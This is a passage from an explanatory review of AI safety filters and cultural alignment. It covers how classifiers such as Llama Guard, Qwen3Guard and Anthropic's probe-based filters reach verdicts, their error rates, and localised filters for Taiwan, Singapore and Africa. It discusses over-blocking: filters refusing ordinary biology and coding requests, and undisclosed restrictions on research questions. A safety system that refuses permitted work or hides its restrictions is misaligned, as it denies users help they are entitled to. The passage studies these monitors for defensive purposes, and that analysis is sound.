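A model that closely matches a country's average is more likely to misjudge people who differ from that average. An evaluator in India praised a trained model for suggesting a WhatsApp group to plan a family reunion, calling this "quintessentially Indian". The local detail was useful in that case, but the same tendency could lead a model to assume that an Indian woman wants to put her family before her job. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates representing a culture from stereotyping it. A developer can reduce the risk by using national values only as a starting point and giving priority to anything users say about their own values.

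Training for opinions can also damage other skills. After training on American survey answers, Jo's 1-billion-parameter model did worse on general knowledge in nearly all the subjects he reported. He suspects that training it to match opinions on multiple-choice questions interfered with its answers to questions that have a correct answer. His television-quiz version improved in general knowledge, but it left about a third of its stories unfinished and told jokes without punchlines. The loss isn't inevitable, since Agarwal and colleagues' Brazilian model scored 63.7 percent on the same knowledge test, compared with 63.2 percent before training. But Jo's results show that developers need to test abilities that seem unrelated to the training.

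Values learned on one subject carry over only partly to others. In Jo's experiments, the largest gains were between related subjects, as when training on politics or COVID-19 improved answers about trust in institutions. PLURAL improved results on seven of the nine GLOBE dimensions on average, but results on humane orientation got worse and those on gender egalitarianism hardly changed. Agarwal and colleagues think the model's earlier safety training may have made it harder to shift the model toward less egalitarian answers. If so, the original developer's guardrail still limited the new training, and a government that wanted the model to match its public's views on gender equality would have to argue for removing that guardrail.

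Both studies tested models that answer questions. Good behaviour in chat may not carry over to a model that acts on its own, as Kutasov and colleagues found with Claude. PLURAL's training data also consist entirely of advice in English. A model trained on them might advise the woman in English to involve her brother in the decision, but leave him out when it books their father's carers in Hindi.

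## Filters that check requests and answers

Instructions and training make a model less likely to give a forbidden answer but don't rule one out, so large developers also check requests and answers with filters. An operator can change or test a filter separately from the model.

### How a filter reaches a verdict

Many filters follow the design that Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, described for Meta. Llama Guard receives a prompt with four parts:

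- the policy, a numbered list of forbidden categories that describes what each one covers
- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's
- the conversation
- the form of the verdict, which is "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the numbers of any categories the text violates

In Meta's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The filter should allow the question but mark the answer as unsafe in the criminal planning category.

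Meta's staff labelled 13,997 requests and answers to train the filter. In some examples, they deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the label to "safe". This taught the filter to apply the policy it was given instead of a fixed idea of harm.

Like any language model, the filter assigns a probability to each word it might write, so every verdict comes with a score. Suppose it gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.7. The system blocks the text if the operator has set the threshold at 0.5, but lets it through if the threshold is 0.9. A tutoring app for children might use a low threshold and a hospital a high one. A score of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean that 70 percent of such texts are harmful, so the operator has to test thresholds on labelled examples.

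### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Recall is the share of harmful items that a filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly blocks. Precision is the share of blocked items that really are harmful. It depends on how common harmful requests are:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of requests that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. The top of the fraction is the share of all requests that are harmful and blocked. The bottom adds the share that are harmless and blocked.

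Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The table shows what an invented filter might do at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99% | 5% | 990 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |

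At the middle threshold, the filter classifies 99 percent of requests correctly, but more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks are harmless. Raising the threshold improves precision but lets four times as many harmful requests through.

Published tests tend to hide this problem because such a large share of their items is harmful. In Llama Guard's data, about 48 percent of the requests were harmful. On a test split evenly between harmful and harmless requests, the filter in the middle row would have 99 percent precision.

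Many papers report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filter's F1 score also depends on the mix of requests. The same filter would have an F1 of 0.97 on the evenly split test and 0.16 in the service. An operator can use F1 scores to compare filters on the same test, but not to predict how many users a filter will wrongly block.

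### Fixed categories, a middle class and written policies

Llama Guard comes with six categories, including violence and hate, sexual content, and self-harm. An operator can substitute others. Inan and colleagues tested how well this works on examples that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect filter. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 when the prompt also included descriptions and a few examples. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.856. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with assistants, Llama Guard scored only 0.626, though the other tools did worse.

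Labelling material only "safe" or "unsafe" works better for a bomb recipe than for a crude joke, which one service might allow and another forbid. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an Alibaba filter with a third class, "controversial", for material whose harmfulness depends on the context or on who is judging it. The filter treats controversial material as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

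Few training examples were labelled controversial, so the team used filters to find more. It split its training data in half and trained two versions of a filter on each half, varying the mix of examples to make one strict and the other lenient. Both versions then judged the other half, and the team labelled an item controversial if they disagreed. People may often disagree about these items too, but this procedure did not involve asking them.

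Which of the two modes scored higher depended on the test. On ToxicChat, the largest version had an F1 of 82.8 (out of 100) in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On Aegis, loose mode scored 76.0 and strict mode 91.4. The people who labelled ToxicChat evidently applied a less strict standard than those who labelled Aegis.

The report gives this version an average of 90.0 on seven English tests of requests, against 79.4 for Llama Guard 3 and 75.9 for Llama Guard 4. But that average uses whichever mode did better on each test. An operator has to pick one mode in advance, and either mode averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of the best competing filter. A streaming version judges each token as the model writes it, so it can stop an answer partway through, but it is somewhat less accurate.

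OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy supplied by the operator each time it judges a text and reasons about how the policy applies, according to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). It has no built-in list of categories. The operator can read the reasoning and choose how much of it the filter does. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that operators can change the rules by editing a document, which takes hours instead of weeks.

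This flexibility doesn't bring higher accuracy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports an F1 of 79.3 on ToxicChat for the larger, 120-billion-parameter version, slightly below the 20-billion-parameter version and below the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in loose mode. Maginative reports that the larger version was right 46.3 percent of the time on an internal test with several policies, compared with 43.2 percent for GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that reasoning takes time and computation. A written policy is most useful when the rules are new or change often, or when nobody has labelled enough examples.

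### What leading laboratories run

Slow reasoning about every message is impractical for a large service. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI uses a fast classifier to spot dangerous topics and calls one that needs more computation only when necessary. Even so, OpenAI said in 2025 that safety reasoning had used as much as 16 percent of its total computation in some recent launches.

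Cunningham and colleagues study Anthropic's filter meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It checked requests and answers separately, so it could miss an answer written in a code that only the request explained. Its successor checks each answer together with the request.

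Using a larger classifier to read both the request and the answer increased the filter's computation by half, and Anthropic then looked for ways to reduce it. As Claude writes, its network computes internal values, called activations, for every token. A probe multiplies these values by learned weights and adds the results to produce a score. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. For models the size of Google's Gemma 3, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs 8 billion. In training, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it.

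When the probe's score is high enough, which happens for about 5.5 percent of traffic, the system also calls a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier a weight of 0.45. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm at this stage leads only to a second check.

| Anthropic's filter | Computing cost (earlier filter = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
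|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The first version of the filter added about 24 percent to the cost of running the model, while the newest adds less than 1 percent.

A refusal rate of 0.05 percent means that the filter blocks one request in 2,000, but it doesn't measure how many of those blocks are mistakes. Precision, the share of blocks that are correct, can't be higher than π divided by the refusal rate, where π is the share of all requests that really seek help with such a weapon. If π were one in 100,000, at most 2 percent of the blocks would be correct. Still, the filter would block very few users.

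Filters that cover more subjects can block more. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported only that the filters activated in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this upper limit isn't directly comparable with the 0.05 percent figure.

### When a filter without errors is possible

Amer and colleagues asked whether better engineering could eliminate a filter's mistakes. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts, which is decidable if some algorithm can take any text, always finish, and correctly determine whether it is forbidden. They proved that if a model can output any string of characters, a filter with no errors exists exactly when the policy is decidable.

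Half of the proof is immediate. If such an algorithm exists, the operator can use it as the filter.

For the other half, suppose that someone has a filter with no errors, which reads a request and the model's answer. The following steps would determine whether the policy forbids any given text:

1. List all combinations of a request and a random seed, the input that fixes the model's random choices, in some order.
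2. Run the model on one combination after another until it outputs the text. This search always ends, because the model can output any string.
3. Give the filter the text, together with the request that produced it.
4. Accept the filter's verdict, which must be right because the filter makes no errors.

These steps are an algorithm that decides the policy. So if a policy has no such algorithm, it has no error-free filter either.

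For an undecidable policy, every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a filter were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would produce an algorithm that decides the policy, which is impossible. A filter that stops every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

A ban on certain phrases is decidable because a program can search for them, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a user's files is undecidable. For any program that leaves the files alone, someone could write a second program that runs the first and then deletes the files. The second program is harmful only if the first one finishes, so a perfect filter would have to determine whether the first one finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

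### What the theorem leaves open

Real models have a maximum output length, so they can produce only a finite number of texts. An error-free filter therefore exists in principle, as a table that lists the right verdict for each text. But for answers of ordinary length, the table would be too large to store, and no single method can fill it in for every length limit.

The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error. For any pattern of use, some finite collection of texts covers, say, 99.9 percent of what the model writes. A filter that classified each of these texts correctly and blocked everything else would let nothing forbidden through and would wrongly block less than 0.1 percent of answers. Amer and colleagues prove that such filters exist, but not that anyone can build them.

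A low average error does little to limit the damage from people who search for a filter's mistakes. If a share α of uses are attacks, each attack succeeds with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. Suppose one use in 10,000 is an attack, one attack in 100 succeeds, and each success costs 50 million dollars. The expected loss is then at least 50 dollars per use, no matter how accurate the filter is with everyone else.

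For these reasons, Amer and colleagues object to rules that a system must "never" produce something defined by its meaning or effect. They want a policy to state what error rate it tolerates, for which use and against what kind of attacker, and who reviews the mistakes. A regulator might require a filter to catch 95 percent of the prohibited requests written by a panel of specialists and to block no more than one ordinary request in 2,000. A company could be held to that standard, whereas it could only break a promise of perfection or interpret it loosely. The recommendation is a judgement about policy and doesn't follow from the theorem. It would be sensible even without the theorem, because filters also make many mistakes under decidable policies.

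Sometimes an operator can avoid the problem by controlling actions instead of text. If a monitor checks every action before an agent takes it and can block it, the monitor can enforce a ban on deleting certain files without error, because it only has to recognise the forbidden action, not predict what a program will do. This doesn't help when the harm comes from a message's content.

### The harm done by blocking too much

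Amer and colleagues argue that wrongly blocking a request can be dangerous, because the blocked answer may contain a warning or a remedy. For example, a security tool might withhold the unfamiliar idea that someone needs to find a flaw. They add that their theorem only counts texts and doesn't show that the blocked ones are valuable.

Anthropic chose to block many harmless requests when it launched Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its filters to stop some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A user who gets slightly past the filter then reaches only this margin, not the dangerous material beyond it. Fable 5's margin was much larger than any earlier model's. The classifier that Anthropic added after the June 2026 export controls also flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often.

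At first, the filter blocked almost everything in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the filter was this broad because the same work can lead to a medicine or a weapon, and people with bad intentions know how to present it as ordinary research. Making a live vaccine, for instance, involves growing the germ it protects against. The company decided that a broad filter was better than holding back the whole model for weeks or months. This disadvantaged students, doctors, nurses, and people who wanted to understand their symptoms or laboratory results, because a less capable model answered their questions.

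The effect was large enough to distort independent tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on *GPQA Diamond*, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent with the filters on. On a test of agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself, compared with a pass rate of 17.6 percent on tasks that the filters diverted to an older model. The overall rate of 22.0 percent implies that the filters diverted about one task in seven.

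Anthropic has since reduced the blocking. In August 2026 it consulted experts inside and outside the company, rewrote the biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier sent about 85 percent fewer biology requests to the weaker model, though Fable 5 still did not answer questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design. Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, so Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin, but its filters made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch. Help Net Security reports that with Fable 5.2, blocks fell by about another 60 percent in cybersecurity and 40 percent in biology.

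These percentages show that the early filters blocked far more than Anthropic now thinks necessary. They don't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes or which users are affected. People who live in certain places or speak certain dialects may be affected more than others. Poor filters can also delay a model for everyone. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic has postponed the general release of some models until it can detect misuse better.

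Over-blocking is worse when users don't know about it, because they can't appeal against a block they can't see. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that, for a short time after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic restricted some requests about language model research without telling users. Anthropic wanted to stop competitors from using Claude to build rival models, but the restrictions could change an answer without the user learning why. After complaints, Anthropic withdrew them, admitted that hiding them had been a mistake, and promised to notify users when it blocks or redirects a request. A notice still doesn't tell users what the missing answer would have contained.

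### Testing a filter against expert judgement

An operator can adjust a filter's threshold precisely and still separate acceptable from unacceptable content in a way that no specialist would. *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?* (Das Antar, Huan and Banovic, 2025) presents a method for finding which guardrails bring a model's output closer to what experts expect. The paper tests instructions in the system prompt, but an operator could use the same method on the categories in a filter's policy.

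The method needs a set of cases with outcomes that experts supplied or confirmed. Each guardrail starts with roughly an even chance of being switched on. The software tries different chances for each guardrail and uses the KL divergence to measure how far the model's overall spread of answers is from the experts'. Combinations that reduce this distance become more probable. A guardrail with a final probability well above one half is worth keeping, one well below it does harm, and one near it makes little difference. The researchers also included decoy guardrails that should not help, to check that the method would reject them. In two trials, on judging CVs and predicting reoffending, the selected guardrails brought the model closer to the experts' expectations than it was with no guardrails.

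Testing every combination of 10 guardrails on 1,000 cases takes 2¹⁰ × 1,000 queries, or about a million, and each added guardrail doubles that number. Das Antar and colleagues suggest training a small network to imitate the model's answers and querying that network instead. Their results apply only to the model they tested.

A more serious weakness is that the method compares only overall distributions. If experts would block 100 of 1,000 requests, a filter that blocks a different 100 still matches their distribution perfectly. The operator must therefore also compare verdicts case by case.

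Precision is fairly easy to measure, because specialists can read a sample of what the filter blocked. Recall is much harder. At the middle threshold in the earlier table, about one in 20,000 of the requests that got through was harmful, so specialists would have to read about 20,000 requests to find one miss. Testers usually write harmful requests themselves instead, so they learn only how the filter handles attacks they have thought of.

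Specialists can also write pairs of requests that look alike but deserve different verdicts. The Qwen team trained its filter on such pairs, for example how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that it would not learn to flag requests just for containing the word "make". A biologist could write much harder pairs, such as a vaccine student's question and a weapon-maker's question about the same virus. At least two specialists should judge each pair independently, because when experts disagree, a filter's failure to match one of them is not clearly an error.

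## Fitting a filter to one society

A filter that works well in one country may work badly in another where people speak the same language, because people who share a language can use its words differently, live under different laws and argue about different things. Makers of filters usually say which languages a filter supports, so an operator in Taiwan might see "Chinese" listed and expect the filter to work there when it may not.

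### One language, different places

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, give the example of same-sex marriage in Singapore and Taiwan. Many people in both places speak Mandarin, but Taiwan legalised same-sex marriage in 2019 and Singapore does not recognise it. A filter may therefore need to treat the same request differently in each place. A request for help planning a wedding between two men is routine in Taipei, but an official service in Singapore might want a member of staff to answer it. A chatbot can respond to a sensitive question by setting out several views, but most filters can only pass it or block it.

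Word use also differs between societies. In Taiwan, *xífù* usually means a daughter-in-law, but elsewhere Mandarin speakers often use it for a wife. In Singapore, people speak Singlish, an everyday mix of English, Chinese and Malay, and add local abbreviations. *LionGuard* (2024) gives examples from the first version of a Singaporean filter of the same name. The filter caught a crude sexual message written largely in such abbreviations, which OpenAI's moderation tool and Llama Guard both missed. But it missed a comment calling Malaysian residents who turn down citizenship "leeches", which the other two caught.

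Neighbouring countries can share a custom but differ in its details. The Songkran festival begins with a Buddhist bathing ritual in Myanmar but ends with it in Thailand, so advice that suits one country is wrong in the other. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish norms specific to one country from those that apply everywhere, and measures how often they confuse culturally similar countries.

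*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate the effects of language and local norms. The test contains 21,640 requests and answers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Some are general requests translated from English. Others ask for content that encourages people to do things they should not do in a particular country, and four annotators judged each of these. Every regional item has an English version, so the researchers could change the language without changing the content.

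They scored 24 filters and general models by the area under the precision-recall curve, scaled to 100. On average, scores on requests were 5 to 6 points lower in a regional language than in English. Scores were about 36 points lower on requests that depended on local norms than on general requests, in both English and regional languages. Translating every request into English would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

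The 36-point drop probably overstates the effect of local norms. The test set that depended on those norms had more borderline requests, which the researchers counted as safe, and this measure tends to fall when harmful items are rarer. But when they scored answers instead of requests, and counted borderline answers as harmful, the drop was still about 21 points.

### Building TWGuard

Chu and colleagues work at Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese telecoms company. Their filter, TWGuard, which they published in April 2026, judges requests but not answers. They built its data in four steps:

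1. They took about 25,000 conversations with an experimental Taiwanese assistant and about 76,000 posts from the gossip board of PTT, a large Taiwanese online forum. They kept only the users' questions and the titles of the posts.
2. They scored these texts with Google's Perspective tool and OpenAI's moderation tool, and used the scores to select 2,939 for people to read.
3. At least two annotators labelled each selected text and settled disagreements by discussion. They found 669 unsafe texts, of which only 48 came from the assistant.
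4. To get more unsafe requests of the kind people send to an assistant, they had a model without safety training turn each of 882 safe requests into three harmful variants. Annotators read the results and kept 633.

The dataset combined 1,302 unsafe texts with 16,832 safe ones, so 7.18 percent of its 18,134 samples were unsafe. Earlier research had found a similar share in real conversations with chatbots.

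The annotators marked requests as unsafe only if they posed a clear risk, and left the rest, including controversial ones, for the model to handle. This choice affects what the filter learns as much as the local vocabulary does, and another Taiwanese team might have set a different threshold.

Chu and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 of the samples, making about one pass through the data on a single graphics card. They chose a model small enough to run on inexpensive hardware so that communities with little money could copy the method.

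### What changed for users

The researchers tested the filter on 665 other samples, 133 unsafe and 532 safe. Recall rose from 0.564 for the original Llama Guard to 0.940 for TWGuard, and the false positive rate fell from 0.026 to 0.002.

The table applies these rates to 10,000 requests, of which 718 are unsafe, the same share as in the full dataset. The last column is for a version that the researchers trained on only 1,078 samples, half of them unsafe and none generated.

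| | Llama Guard 3 | TWGuard | Version trained on 1,078 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests missed | 313 | 43 | 17 |
| Safe requests blocked | 241 | 19 | 158 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 63% | 97% | 82% |

The small version missed fewer unsafe requests than TWGuard but blocked about eight times as many safe ones. It still made fewer errors of both kinds than the original filter, which is encouraging for countries that could label a thousand texts but not a hundred thousand.

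The figure of 19 is very uncertain because TWGuard wrongly blocked only one of the 532 safe test items. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 percent, which would mean blocking nearly 100 safe requests out of 10,000.

### What the other filters got wrong

Llama Guard missed 58 of the 133 unsafe requests. About 69 percent of these were gossip-style questions, a habit on Taiwanese internet forums of phrasing an insult or provocation as a request for information. One example was a question about how many more years it would take for homosexuals to die out now that they could marry. It contains no threat or slur, so a filter that relies on literal meaning would treat it as a question about demography. Other missed requests used sexual slang from Taiwanese Hokkien, a separate Chinese language that people often mix with Mandarin. Writers had spelled the slang with Chinese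 characters chosen for their sound, so the characters' usual meanings gave little indication of what it meant.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard made the opposite mistake. In strict mode it caught far more of the unsafe requests, but it wrongly blocked 21 safe ones, 18 of them about politics. One was a request to write, in the role of Taiwan's president, a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine and what it might mean for Taiwan. The Taiwanese annotators considered this ordinary civic discussion. Qwen3Guard's looser mode cut the false positive rate to about a third, but it also missed more of the unsafe requests.

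These two failures probably need different remedies. Llama Guard did not recognise what the gossip-style questions meant, while Qwen3Guard seems to have understood the political requests and applied a stricter standard than Taiwanese users would want. An operator might correct the second problem by changing a rule, but no rule against hatred helps a filter that does not recognise the hatred. (The section on who sets the limits discusses whether a state may use filters to restrict political speech.)

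### How far to trust the TWGuard results

The test items came from the same pool as the training data, and the same team labelled both. TWGuard had therefore learned that team's standard from texts written in the same two places, while the other filters had not. Its lead might shrink on requests from other groups, such as a bank's customers or a school's pupils, or if other Taiwanese people labelled the test items. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the data to test on a second Taiwanese dataset.

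The pre-screening may also have made the task easier. Most of the safe examples are texts that the general tools had scored as low in toxicity, so the test probably contains few harmless requests that look dangerous. If those tools missed an insult in local slang, it could have entered the data as a safe example. A team that repeats the method should have people read a random sample of the low-scoring texts too.

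TWGuard's F1 score on the ToxicChat conversations was 0.645, compared with 0.538 for the original Llama Guard. This is some evidence that training on Taiwanese text did not make the filter worse at general moderation, but it adds no evidence about how well the filter fits Taiwan.

### Local text or adapted English

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, also began with local text but trained a much smaller program. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that sends each text to an OpenAI model, which turns it into 3,072 numbers representing its meaning. A classifier of 3.2 megabytes, about the size of a photograph, then uses these numbers to estimate whether the text is unsafe, which of six kinds of harm it contains and how severe the harm is.

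LionGuard 2's training set had 26,207 texts, most of them comments from Singaporean forums. To save on labelling, the team compared six language models with six human labellers, then used the three models that agreed most with the people to label every text. LionGuard 2 scored an F1 of 88.1 on a test of Singlish, compared with 69.6 for the best of six commercial and open-weight filters. The comparison favours LionGuard 2, because members of the team also wrote the test and used it to choose the OpenAI model.

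The results were more informative when the team kept the design the same and changed the training data. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English datasets alone. Using both gave 81.5, so the English data added very little. Machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments made the filter worse, perhaps because the translation lost the insult or got it wrong.

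LionGuard 2 is weaker in Tamil, one of Singapore's official languages. It scored 66.6 on the Tamil part of the same test, below the 73.4 of Google's filter. On Tasawong and colleagues' test of seven Southeast Asian countries, it had the lowest average score of any system tested at judging answers. This is not a serious criticism, since the filter was made for Singapore, where the government now uses it, but it shows that one country's filter may be of little help to its neighbours.

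NVIDIA's *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) adapted an English safety dataset to other cultures to avoid collecting local text. A language model picked out the examples tied to a particular culture, and a second model rewrote them for each target culture. In the Indian version, for example, a request for a joke about Jews became a request for a joke about Sardars, a term for Sikhs. Software then translated the data into eight languages and removed poor translations. With the English originals, this produced 386,661 samples without any human labelling.

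Most of the benefit came from translation. NVIDIA's earlier English filter had an average F1 of 64.2 on tests in several languages, and training on translated data raised it to 81.7. Adding the cultural rewriting raised it only to 82.8, and further improvements brought it to 84.2. The tests mostly covered general safety, so they may not have measured the full effect of the rewriting.

The method also has a weakness that more data would not fix. After rewriting an example, Joshi and colleagues had several models judge it again, and they kept it only if the verdict matched the English original's. This check removes rewriting errors, but when a request is acceptable in one culture and harmful in another, as might happen between Singapore and Taiwan, it also removes at least one version. The filter can therefore learn how people in another country express a familiar harm, but hardly anything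 about harms that only they recognise. Joshi and colleagues accept that their fixed list of categories may miss such harms.

A third approach is to generate regional examples from the start. For *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had models write requests and answers on 53 cultural topics in eight languages, each from the viewpoint of a person of a given country, age and sex. A model then scored each item ten times on a five-step scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and the researchers averaged the scores. An item counted as harmful if its average reached 0.66, and as "sensitive" if the average fell in the middle third of the scale. For example, four scores of 0.5, four of 0.75 and two of 1 average 0.7, so the item would be labelled harmful.

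This produced about 870,000 samples per language. Thirty-two native speakers each checked 100 samples and judged about 8 percent poor in both writing and labelling. Most of these were in Burmese, so the method worked least well in a language where local data is especially scarce.

The 8-billion-parameter SEA-Guard scored 59.0 on requests that were written in regional languages and depended on local norms, while a Qwen3Guard model of the same size scored 47.6. SEA-Guard still made many mistakes on these requests. On answers to them, the two models scored almost the same, at 71.3 and 71.1. Tasawong and colleagues also found in early experiments that adding general safety data made the filter better at detecting general harms but worse at detecting local ones, so an operator may have to decide which matters more or run two filters.

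### Giving a general filter a local policy

An operator can write local rules into a policy for a filter such as gpt-oss-safeguard instead of retraining one. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in ten African languages. They started with questions that 155 doctors, teachers, religious leaders, lawyers and other experts from six African countries had written for a Google project. In one question, the writer describes a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm.

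GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond in that country. Other models wrote two conversations for each policy, one that followed it and one that broke it, and Google Translate translated the policies and conversations into the African languages. The filters then had to recognise the violations. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. Llama Guard 3 and CultureGuard judge by fixed categories, while the other filters apply the policy they receive.

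| Model | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, a general model | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

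The best policy-reading filter did much better than either filter with fixed categories. This is partly because the filters had to judge whether a conversation broke particular rules, and only some of them could apply those rules. But an operator with local rules needs a filter to make the same kind of judgment.

All these models did worse in African languages, and most did worse still when the policy was also in the African language. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard lost almost half its score. An operator might therefore get better verdicts from an English policy, but fewer of the people it protects could read it and object to it. Error rates also varied widely by language, from 19 percent for Swahili to 41 percent for Ewe in a comparison of selected models using English policies.

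The policies are less local than they may seem, because GPT-5 wrote the rules and the experts wrote the questions. Software checked the form of the English rules, but not whether a Ghanaian nurse or a Kenyan teacher would agree with them. Some of the translations were also poor, and only 98 of the 388 Igbo test items passed an automatic quality check. The results are good evidence about whether filters can follow a policy in these languages, but weaker evidence about whether they can protect what people in these countries value.

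An operator can also take the rules from the law. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from 17 regulatory documents in 13 jurisdictions, working in the original languages, and had legal professionals check them. They then generated 51,000 test and training items from the rules. Speakers of each language agreed with the labels about 82 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter filter on part of this data. The filter can take a policy as input and output an explanation with its verdict. It had the highest F1 on the rest of the data, though training on the same dataset gave it an advantage there. Laws on AI have an authority that a company's categories lack, but they don't list the taboos that make up much of Tasawong and colleagues' test.

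Even a well-written policy can produce different verdicts in different languages. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* put 30 questions about asylum to three language models, in English and Farsi, and had three policy-reading filters judge the answers. Each filter judged every answer under an English policy and again under a Farsi policy with the same meaning. Depending on which model had written the answers, this is how often the verdict changed substantially:

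- FlowJudge: 0 to 3 percent of answers
- GPT-5-nano, a general model used as a filter: 10 to 21 percent
- Glider: 36 to 53 percent

FlowJudge may have been consistent only because it gave nearly everything a high score. The filters also sometimes criticised an answer for things it did not contain, and did so more often when the policy or the answer was in Farsi.

The same study gives an example of why local policies are worth the trouble. Advice to contact one's embassy is harmless for a tourist who has lost a passport, but it could expose a political asylum seeker to arrest. A general filter has no basis for blocking it. However, a local policy doesn't enable a filter to check whether a law quoted in an answer is out of date. Mozilla.ai's follow-up, *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, reports a demonstration in which 35 conference participants compared filters with and without tools such as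 web search. The verdicts agreed 90 percent of the time, but in one case the filter with tools found a factual error that the other missed.

### Retraining or a policy

Retraining can take very little computation. Tan and colleagues retrained LionGuard 2's classifier in 60 seconds on an ordinary processor, while retraining Llama Guard on similar data took 16 hours on a powerful graphics card and gave comparable results. Labelling takes much more effort. For TWGuard, people had to read about 5,600 texts, including generated ones, and at least two people read each original. A policy avoids most of this work at the start, but the operator still needs labelled local examples to check whether the filter follows it. About a thousand examples were enough to retrain Llama Guard for Taiwan, so an operator that has collected a proper test set already has nearly enough examples to retrain a filter.

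A retrained filter takes less computation to run than a filter with a long policy, which has to find the clauses that apply and reason from them each time, as *LPG* (2026) points out. Newer filters have reduced the gap. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA filter with 4 billion parameters, trained partly on the CultureGuard data, that applies a supplied policy to a text in about 33 milliseconds. Its F1 on tests of custom policies was 0.85 whether or not it wrote out its reasoning first. An operator could therefore skip the written reasoning for most requests and ask for it only when a user appeals.

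A policy is also quicker to change than a retrained filter, because retraining requires someone to find and relabel the affected examples first. GovTech may also have to retrain LionGuard 2 whenever OpenAI changes the model that produces the numbers. But editing a policy doesn't guarantee that the verdicts will change. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image filters, found that recognising unsafe content and adjusting to a new policy are different abilities. Larger models were better at adjusting, but size alone did not solve the problem. After each edit, the operator should test some examples whose verdict should change and some whose verdict should stay the same.

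Accuracy is harder to compare, because nobody has tested both methods properly on the same society. A policy can work well when its rules are clear and the filter handles the language well. In *CourtGuard* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard was given Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and correctly classified 90 percent of a sample of edits without retraining. In Chu and colleagues' Taiwanese test, the same filter wrongly blocked 7 percent of safe requests, more than any other filter tested. But it was using Llama Guard's general policy, so the result doesn't show how well it would work with a Taiwanese one.

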